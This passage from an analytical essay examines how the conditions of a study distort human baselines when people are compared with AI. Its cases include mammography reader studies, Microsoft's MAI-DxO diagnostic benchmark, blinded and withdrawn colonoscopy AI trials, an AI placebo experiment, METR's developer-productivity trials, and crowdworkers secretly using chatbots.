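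measured gap = A − (H + L + δ) = (A − H) − L − δ

Suppose radiologists would score 85 in the clinic, but lose 4 points in test conditions and regain 2 because they want to beat the AI. They score 83, so an AI that scores 84 appears to be a point ahead of them when it is a point behind their clinic score. A researcher who sees only the 83 can't tell how much the test conditions lowered the score or how much the wish to beat the AI raised it. The AI's score may also change outside the test, so correcting the human score would not be enough to predict which would do better with real patients.

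The wider spread in the laboratory also makes the average of a small group of readers less reliable and exaggerates how far the best reader stands above the rest. Whether an AI "beats every doctor in the study" may then depend on one person's unusually good score.

### What could cause it

Doctors may take less care in a study, where a mistake harms nobody. A radiologist who misses a cancer in a study only gets a lower score, without the risk of facing the patient again or being sued. If carelessness alone explained the difference between study and clinic results, both sensitivity and specificity would probably be lower in the study. Scores could also vary more between doctors, since only some will treat the study as seriously as their own patients.

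The unusual share of disease has a different effect, because it changes what a sensible reader should conclude from the same image. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cancer after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often the image's features occur in women with cancer than in women without it. Take a shadow with a ratio of 5. In a clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, it raises the chance of cancer to about 2.5 per cent. In a set like the one that Molins and colleagues used, the same shadow means a chance of about 47 per cent. A reader who notices or guesses that cancers are common should call back more women, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Radiologists in test conditions do sometimes find more cancers than they do at work, so the laboratory effect need not always make them look worse.

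Withholding a patient's earlier images should mainly produce false alarms. In the clinic, a radiologist can often compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, and a spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. Most earlier research reviewed in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that access to previous mammograms improved specificity without changing sensitivity. A reader study that leaves out earlier mammograms would therefore tend to make doctors look too quick to call women back.

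These three causes affect the results differently, so readers can learn more about what went wrong from a study that reports sensitivity and specificity separately than from one that combines them into a single score. But the causes can act together, and any of them could lower specificity.

The location seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test-set readings that Australian radiologists completed at workshops with 237 that others completed at their own workplaces, and found no significant overall difference. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, so the study could have missed a real difference. Both groups were also reading test sets, which lack the stakes and case mix of ordinary practice even when read at work.

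### Microsoft's diagnostic AI against physicians

The most prominent recent comparison between an AI and doctors involves a much harder task than reading mammograms. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five roles on a medical panel: ranking the most likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, objecting to wasteful spending, and checking the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis.

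Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested AI on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published to teach doctors. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then types questions and test orders to a separate language model, which holds the full case file and reveals only what the request would have uncovered. If the original report doesn't mention a test, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

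The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same typed interface as the AI and completed an average of 36 cases each, drawn from the 56 most recent cases. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The physicians got 19.9 per cent of their diagnoses right, and the best of them got 41 per cent. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5 per cent of all 304 cases right.

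Two possible faults in this comparison matter little. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases probably didn't inflate their lead. Physicians also mostly agreed with the automatic marking. They re-marked 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from doctors, and disagreed with the marking model on five. In four of those, they thought it had been too strict.

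The ban on outside sources is a more serious problem. Nori and colleagues imposed it because the cases are available online and some search engines display AI-written summaries, but they acknowledged that doctors normally consult textbooks, guidelines and colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that the study had removed the resources that define modern practice. They also argued that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

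A revised study, published in *Science* in October 2026, included scores for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) was published the same month. The table gives the results for the complex cases, with the 2026 figures from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Version | What physicians could consult | Physicians (%) | MAI-DxO (%) | Gap (points) |
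|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | No outside sources | 19.9 | 85.5 | 65.6 |
| 2026 paper | No reference materials | 22 | 83 | 61 |
| 2026 paper | Textbooks and online references | 36 | 83 | 47 |

The AI's score hardly changed between the two versions, but its reported advantage over doctors shrank. Nori and colleagues described their system as four times as accurate as physicians, using the 80 per cent that a cheaper version scored. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) later described it as "more than twice as accurate". Most of that change came from letting the doctors look things up.

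### How much of the gap depends on the conditions

In the 2026 figures, reference materials closed 14 of the 61 points, or almost a quarter of the gap. That estimate assumes that the doctors with references were otherwise similar to those without them. Allowing references also brings back the problems that led Nori and colleagues to ban outside sources. Unless the researchers prevented it, a doctor searching the web could find the published case or read an AI-written summary, which would be a form of convergence. Either would make 36 per cent too high as a measure of what doctors can do with references alone.

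The choice of cases also matters. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent, a gap of 33 points. The AI did about as well as it had on the complex cases, but the doctors did better. The smaller gap fits the idea that rare diseases put generalists at a particular disadvantage, though the two sets differ in too many ways to attribute it to any one difference. None of the patients in the complex cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so those cases could not show how often the doctors or the AI would raise a false alarm.

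The effect of low stakes is harder to assess. The 2025 physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible and did not tell them whether their answers were right. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, or about seven hours for 36 cases. Some may have settled for a plausible guess instead of ordering another test. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though that could reflect skill as much as effort. Too little testing is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because one version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9 per cent accuracy while spending less per case than the doctors ($2,396 against $2,963).

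The physicians also worked alone, whereas in practice they would refer many of these patients to specialists. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 comparison did not include specialist teams either. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If four doctors each had a 36 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one of them was right would be

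1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ = 0.83

which matches the AI's score. Real groups of generalists would do worse than this, because a case that baffles one doctor will often baffle the others, and the group would still have to recognise the right answer. Specialists, on the other hand, might start from well above 36 per cent. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a hospital's whole team, and the answer depends on what the AI would replace. In a remote clinic with a single doctor, the individual score is the more relevant baseline, provided the doctor can use the references that would be available there.

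So the conditions account for a substantial part of the gap, including a measurable part due to references. The AI still leads individual generalists by a wide margin on these cases. How it would compare with a specialist team is unknown.

### What the doctors knew about the AI

The preprint lists what the physicians were forbidden to use but doesn't state whether they knew that researchers would compare them with an AI, so this evidence can't show how any such knowledge affected their scores. They may well have guessed, because the instructions told them not to use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and they were typing questions to a language model.

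If only some of the doctors guessed, the baseline shifts by less than the full awareness effect. With a share s of them aware of the comparison,

shift in the average = s × δ

so a δ of 5 points would move the average by 2 if 40 per cent had worked it out. Researchers could at least estimate s by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was for.

No reader study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied what doctors were told about an AI comparison, so even the sign of δ for doctors is a guess. Professional pride might make them try harder, like the students who thought an artificial agent had beaten them. Or they might give up sooner on a case they expect the machine to solve, especially when no patient is waiting for the answer.

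Awareness of being compared with an AI could explain the whole 47-point gap on Microsoft's complex cases only if it had cut the doctors' accuracy by more than half. A shift of a few points matters much more in mammography, where an AI and a radiologist may perform almost equally well.

Researchers could measure δ in a reader study by telling a randomly chosen half of the doctors that an AI would be scored on the same cases. δ might be different in the clinic, because doctors may care more about being compared with an AI when they have no patient to worry about. Gur and colleagues' design, which involves no AI, estimates L instead.

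In Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This is closer to practice because real patients restore the stakes and a more ordinary mix of illness. But unless the hospital runs the study as a silent trial, without telling the physicians, they may know they are being compared with an AI. A change in their performance could then come from the real patients, from knowing about the comparison, or from both.

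## Colonoscopy trials with real, sham and withdrawn AI

Colonoscopy researchers have hidden from doctors whether an AI was working during examinations of real patients. Using real patients avoids the low stakes and unusual case mix of a reader study. Researchers have also measured doctors' performance before an AI was introduced, on days when it was off, and after it was removed. The AI assisted doctors in all of these studies, so none of them tests the effect of knowing that one is being compared with an AI. They show how doctors' unaided scores can change once they expect an AI's help or have got used to it.

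### Why the detection rate depends on attention

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining on the way back. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, which are benign growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* gives the recommended target as 25 per cent overall, with 20 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

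Adenomas are easy to miss. They can lie behind a fold, or be flat and the same colour as the lining around them, so the doctor has to expose and inspect the whole colon and recognise what is there. Some trials examine each patient twice in a row to count what the first examination missed. A 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, described in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, found that doctors missed 35.3 per cent of adenomas without AI and 16.1 per cent with it. An unaided doctor who looked harder would therefore have many more adenomas to find. Doctors would find it hard to raise their detection rate in any other way, because a pathologist has to confirm that the tissue is an adenoma.

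### Hiding the AI from the doctor

Most detection systems draw a box on the doctor's screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon, so the doctor knows whether the system is on. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, a trial of one such system, describes blinding the doctor as unfeasible for this reason.

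*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial at a hospital in Sichuan, China, in which neither the patient nor the doctor knew whether the real system or a sham AI was running. A computer randomly assigned each patient to one or the other. The system's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts.

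Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34.1%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (27.6%) with the sham, an odds ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). The difference was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 12.3 calculated from the counts, so the benefit could be anything from negligible to very large.

In an open trial, doctors who want the AI to succeed might search more carefully when it is on, or less carefully when it is off. Neither bias could have produced Wang's result as long as the blinding held. The blinding may have been slightly imperfect, because a real system's alerts should lead to polyps more often than a sham's, and a doctor could have started to guess which system was running partway through an examination.

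Wang's team had run an open trial of a detection system a year earlier, with 1,058 patients. *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening* gives its detection rates as 29.1 per cent with the AI and 20.3 per cent without. The gain of 8.8 points is larger than in the blinded trial, but the difference could easily be chance. The control groups' detection rates differed more, at 27.6 per cent with the sham in the blinded trial and 20.3 per cent in the open trial. Perhaps doctors looked harder when they thought an AI might be running and knew an observer was following the examination. But the two trials had different patients, which could explain the whole gap.

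### Smaller gains in everyday practice

Open trials have mostly found that AI helps, while studies closer to ordinary practice have often found no benefit. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports on a three-month evaluation of a detection system at Stanford's largest outpatient unit. The doctors received the standard training, could switch the system off and were not told any hypotheses. They used it in 97 per cent of eligible examinations, but their detection rate was no higher than before.

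*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomized trial by Maas and colleagues at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. They analyzed 497 patients and also found almost no difference. The table compares these results with those of earlier trials.

| Study | Design | Without AI (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 2019 trial | Open randomized trial | 20.3 | 29.1 |
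| Repici's 2020 trial | Open randomized trial | 40.4 | 54.8 |
| Soleymanjahi's meta-analysis | 44 randomized trials | 36.7 | 44.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Randomized trial with a sham | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Maas's trial | Open randomized trial in everyday practice | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Ladabaum and colleagues | Before and after, in routine practice | 41.8 | 40.1 |

Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that awareness might explain part of the contrast. Doctors in the open trials knew the hypotheses and must have realised that they could influence the results for a new technology. They may have exposed the lining more thoroughly when the AI was on. Wang's blinded result makes it unlikely that this explains the whole benefit, though that result comes from a single hospital.

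*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists (doctors who perform these examinations). Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and stopped using the system. A trial protocol keeps everyone using the AI, so its benefit should look larger in trials than in ordinary practice. This can't explain the Stanford result, because the doctors there almost always left the system on. They might still have ignored its alerts, or inspected the lining less thoroughly because they trusted it to catch what they missed.

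The results also conflict less than they seem to. The rates in Soleymanjahi's meta-analysis correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.39. Ladabaum and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.14 after allowing for changes at other Stanford units. Their confidence interval, 0.83 to 1.56, includes the meta-analysis figure. Maas's trial was smaller still, and its result is compatible with a gain of 8 percentage points.

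### Did doctors without AI beat their earlier rates?

If compensatory rivalry affected these trials, doctors in the control groups should have found more adenomas than they did before the trial. A randomized trial usually can't show this, because it compares two groups over the same period and has no data on the doctors' earlier performance.

The Stanford study does have earlier detection rates. Its control sites were five other units in the same health system, where the researchers did not tell doctors about the AI evaluation. Detection at the control sites was much the same as before. The odds ratio of 1.14 suggests that it fell slightly, since the ratio is above 1 even though detection at the AI site dropped a little. Doctors who don't know about an AI have no reason to compete with it, so this result is weak evidence against rivalry. It is better evidence that unaided detection stays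 fairly stable over a few months when nobody announces a comparison. Some of these doctors may still have heard about the evaluation, because the researchers did not try to limit casual conversation between units.

Doctors at four Polish centres did know about the AI, and their unaided detection fell. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from these centres, which had joined a randomized trial of AI in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The study compared examinations on the days without AI with those from the three months before the system arrived. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system's introduction, so that doctors had time to get used to it.

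The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The loss seems to have involved the less dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and found cancer in six patients before the AI arrived and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a change.

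### What else could explain the Polish result

A heavier workload is a serious alternative explanation for the fall in detection. The two periods were of similar length, but the same 19 doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier one and 1,382 in the later one (734 of them with AI), an increase of 74 per cent. Busier doctors may hurry or tire, and the analysis did not adjust for workload. Comparing days with and without AI would not reveal this effect, because a heavier schedule could have lowered detection on both.

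The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. But the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should raise detection, because men had 1.8 times the odds. These changes roughly cancel out. Adjusting for age and sex moved the odds ratio from 0.73 (calculated from the counts) to 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the recorded differences between patients don't explain the drop in detection. Unrecorded differences might, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

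*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds seasonal variation and longer trends to the possible causes. The colonoscopy study compared autumn with winter and had no centres without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed that winter.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could see when the system was off, and their centres were taking part in a trial of it. Some may have searched less carefully without the AI because they considered that the inferior condition, or because they hoped the AI would do well, which would be an awareness effect. If they had become used to waiting for the system's detection box, the drop would instead be a change in H. In an eye-tracking study, Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less when a detection system was on. This makes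 the second explanation plausible, but it does not show that the habit persists when the system is off.

### What happened after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in Norway, found no lasting loss in detection. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which can be determined without a pathologist. The table also lists the Polish and Stanford rates, which count adenomas of any size, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

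| Doctors | Before AI (%) | AI on (%) | AI off, but in use on other days (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 41.8 | 40.1 | – | – |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | – | 22.4 | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | – | 27.2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | – | 36.3 |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed compared with before was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, their rate would fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so a loss of about 5 percentage points remains possible. The less experienced doctors improved with the AI and did not clearly change once it was gone. However, they were still learning, and the first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The study would also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller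 than 5 millimetres.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The drop may fade once the AI is gone. A drop that appears only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI looks more like a change in attention or effort than a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after an AI system was introduced. That study has the same weakness as the Norwegian one, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

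### Baselines from before and after exposure

If exposure to AI does lower unaided detection, researchers will get a different human baseline depending on when they measure it. Let H₀ be the unaided rate before exposure, H₁ the same doctors' unaided rate afterwards, and T their rate with AI. A trial among exposed doctors then measures

T − H₁ = (T − H₀) + (H₀ − H₁)

The trial's estimate of the AI's benefit includes the last term, which is the loss from exposure. Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by 6.0 points, as it did in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and that with AI they detect adenomas in 30 per cent of patients. The measured gain would be 7.6 points, but the gain over their original rate would be only 1.6 points.

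Randomization does not remove this problem, because the same doctors usually treat patients in both groups. Blinding does not remove it either, because a doctor who has lost skill will also do worse with a sham. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, Budzyń's team suggested that such losses of skill might have exaggerated AI's benefit in randomized trials. The size of any exaggeration depends on how long the doctors had used AI. In the trial of the cloud-based system, the doctors had not used that system before, so any loss of skill it caused would have had to develop during the trial.

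A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs H₀ to judge whether patients would be better off than they are now, while one that already uses a system needs H₁ to know what would happen if the system failed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work without it. They argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, which would be harmless as long as they can still manage when the AI fails. Researchers comparing people against AI can get H₀ only from earlier records or from people who have not used the technology. Keeping exposed doctors unaware of the comparison would recover H₁ rather than H₀.

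### The placebo effect of AI

People can also perform differently simply because they think an AI is helping. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023). A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants chose which of two letters it had been. They wore electrodes on their fingers and read that, for half of the 400 trials, an AI would adjust the pace to their stress levels. There was no AI, and the pace was random throughout.

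The 58 people in the performance analysis responded in 604 milliseconds on average when the supposed AI was on and 611 when it was off. They were right 90.07 per cent of the time with it and 89.35 per cent without. Both differences were small but statistically significant. Practice had a larger effect on speed, with people responding 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. The researchers varied which condition came first, so practice should not explain why people did better with the sham AI.

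Half of the participants had read that the system made people perform worse and feel more stressed, but they improved about as much as those who had read that it helped. Most people expected to do better with an AI whatever the description said. In an online follow-up with 90 people, which measured only expectations, those who had to prove they had understood the warning were less optimistic but still expected to be faster. Researchers therefore can't rely on a warning to remove the effect.

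It is less certain that belief caused the improvement. Only 27 of the 64 people questioned said they had fully believed in the AI, and the improvement did not depend on their answers. But they answered after learning about the deception, and some may not have wanted to admit that it had worked. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* quotes Welsch as concluding that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. An effect of less than one percentage point would matter mainly in studies where the AI's measured benefit was also small. Expectations might have a larger effect on a long medical examination, where attention can vary more, but the letter task can't show this.

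### What a sham leaves unmeasured

Wang's sham gave both groups of doctors the same reason to expect help, but that expectation could affect the groups differently. Suppose that doctors searching with equal care would find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients without AI and 36 per cent with it. If they relax because they think an AI is watching, their rate might fall to 27 per cent with the sham but only to 35 per cent with the real system, because its alerts catch some of what they miss. The measured gain would then be 8 percentage points instead of 6. If the expectation made doctors more alert, the trial could understate the gain.

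Kloft's experiment has a related gap: participants knew they would do the task both with and without the supposed AI, so they may have slackened when it was off instead of improving when it was on. Kloft and colleagues recommend sham conditions to separate an AI's real effect from that of users' expectations, and suggest not mentioning the AI at all where possible. Neither their experiment nor Wang's trial had a group that was told nothing about an AI.

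The 27.6 per cent in Wang's control group is therefore the adenoma detection rate of doctors who thought an AI might be helping and knew that an observer was following the examination. It is a sound comparison for the real system under those conditions, but it could be higher or lower than the same doctors' rate on an ordinary day. The closest figure to an ordinary-day rate in these studies comes from Stanford's control sites, where the researchers did not announce the AI and used the clinics' routine records.

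## Developers and paid participants who no longer work without AI

Stanford's control sites could supply an ordinary-day figure because the doctors there still worked without AI. Software developers who do are getting harder to find, and some now turn down studies that would make them stop using it. Participants recruited online may secretly use a chatbot when they are supposed to work alone. The people in the studies below were not competing with an AI, so the results don't measure δ. But a baseline changes when people refuse to work without AI, use it secretly or come to depend on it, even if they feel no rivalry.

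### The 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI in software development between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

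Each developer listed work they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use generative AI for each task. When it was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. Because they defined each task before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into more pieces.

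Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2 to 39). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a reduction of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

The 19 per cent comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

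log T = α + β × AI + γ × log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI use and 0 if not. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives 19 per cent. Adjusting for F matters because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, they took 34 per cent longer on average.

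### What awareness could explain

Every developer knew whether AI was allowed on each task. They also knew from the recruitment notice that METR wanted to test how effective AI tools were. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may have changed how the developers worked.

The developers had instructions to use AI as much or as little as they found helpful, but several reported that being in the experiment sometimes led them to use it too much. Those who said they had experimented with AI, or used as much of it as possible, slowed down somewhat more than those who said they had used it normally. The paper does not treat this difference as clear evidence, because each group contained only a few developers.

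One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. If AI makes work easier but slower, people might reasonably prefer it, and 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. The developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry with or without AI. METR had considered bonuses for completed tasks but worried that developers would cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces.

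The screen recordings could have sped up the work without AI more than the work with it. Domenic Denicola, who maintains one of the projects and took part in the trial, wrote that the recordings kept him from getting distracted because "someone was always watching what I was doing". He recorded both kinds of task, but a developer has more opportunity to get distracted while waiting for an AI to produce code than while typing it. Another participant mentioned spending such waits on Twitter. A difference caused by the recordings would be a Hawthorne effect, and randomizing the tasks would not cancel it.

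If AI made no difference, awareness of the comparison must have led the developers to finish the tasks without AI in 16 per cent less time than usual (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84), or to take 19 per cent longer than usual on the tasks with AI. If AI saved the 20 per cent they believed it did, they must have done the tasks without AI in about a third less time than usual (0.80 ÷ 1.19 = 0.67). People seem unlikely to keep up that pace for weeks on their own projects. However, the lower end of the confidence interval is a slowdown of only 2 per cent, which a little extra concentration could produce. Awareness may therefore explain why AI seemed to slow the developers down, but it is unlikely to have hidden a 20 per cent saving.

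The developers expected AI to help, which also counts against an explanation based on rivalry. Anyone who unconsciously worked to confirm that expectation would have made AI look better.

A few developers used AI on tasks where it was not allowed, but too rarely to change the results much. Becker and colleagues checked 54 recordings of these tasks and found that developers had used AI in three, at least once by accident. If developers used AI in 6 per cent of all such tasks, a true slowdown of 20 per cent would be measured as about 19 per cent.

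### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole programming task by themselves. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI and so refused to take part. After the first trial, one participant had said that they would probably not join another for the same reason.

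Others took part but held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had done this. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

Pay also fell, from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks that most of the extra refusals came from higher expectations of AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. The two changes happened at the same time, so the study can't show how many developers would have agreed to work without AI for the original $150.

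The table gives the estimates from both studies. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Number | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The returning developers had better tools than in the first study, but they were also the ones willing to come back for a third of the pay.

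### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Refusals make AI look less useful. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10 per cent of that time on six of the tasks and 60 per cent on the other four.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.0 | 30% |
| Three of the best four withheld | 14 | 11.6 | 17% |
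| All of the best four withheld | 12 | 10.8 | 10% |

The coin toss cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits. The 10 per cent estimate is correct for the six remaining tasks but wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

A study will underestimate how much time AI saves if the developers who benefit most refuse to work without it and so don't take part. For example, if AI saves 30 out of 100 developers 50 per cent of their time and the rest 10 per cent, the average saving is 22 per cent. Without those 30 developers, the study will find a saving of 10 per cent.

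METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. That is likely if refusals and withheld tasks were the only problems, but some of the other problems could make the estimates too high. A developer who hates working without AI may work slowly on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it, a form of resentful demoralization that METR did not measure. A 4 per cent slowdown on those tasks would be enough to produce the whole 4 per cent gain among the new recruits.

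Some developers also failed to finish their tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier than the tasks with it, which would make AI look worse. In the first trial, by contrast, developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, not counting tasks they deliberately dropped for other reasons. That trial's result was much the same among developers who finished everything.

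The time records were less reliable too. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. It is not obvious in which direction either problem would bias the results.

### Measuring gains when nobody works without AI

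METR planned further research, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed task. It also considered letting some developers use AI for all their tasks and others for none. That would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI completely.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the problem by giving everyone an AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

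Participants in such a study don't have to give up AI and can't choose which tasks to submit, but the baseline is now a person with an older AI. If people with Opus 4.6 work s times as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 might work about 1.8 × s times as fast as people without AI, but the pilot provides no information about s. The multiplication is also approximate, since an AI's advantage may depend on how good the result has to be. The 1.8 figure may be all a company needs to decide whether to upgrade, but finding out how people compare with an AI requires measuring people who work without one.

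An analysis by METR (2026) replaced that measurement with an estimate. A language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026, and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates suggested that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI on those tasks. METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people may use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand, and saving ten hours on such a job is worth less than ten hours of their ordinary work. The human baseline is also a model's estimate, so any error in it affects the calculated speedup.

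Surveys have the same drawback, because respondents have to imagine how they would have managed without AI. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The survey report suggests that they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains. If so, knowing about the research changed their answers. There is good reason to be wary of the higher estimates, because the developers in the 2025 trial thought they had saved time when they had lost it.

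### Covert AI use among paid participants

Developers in METR's studies could say openly that they did not want to work without AI. Someone doing a short online job for a dollar or two is more likely to use it without saying so. The first estimates of how often this happens date from 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They then trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT had produced.

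With the usual cut-off, the classifier identified 21 of 46 new summaries as AI-written (46 per cent, 95% confidence interval 31 to 61). With a much stricter cut-off, it identified 15 (33 per cent, interval 20 to 45). The workers' keystroke records supported the result. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

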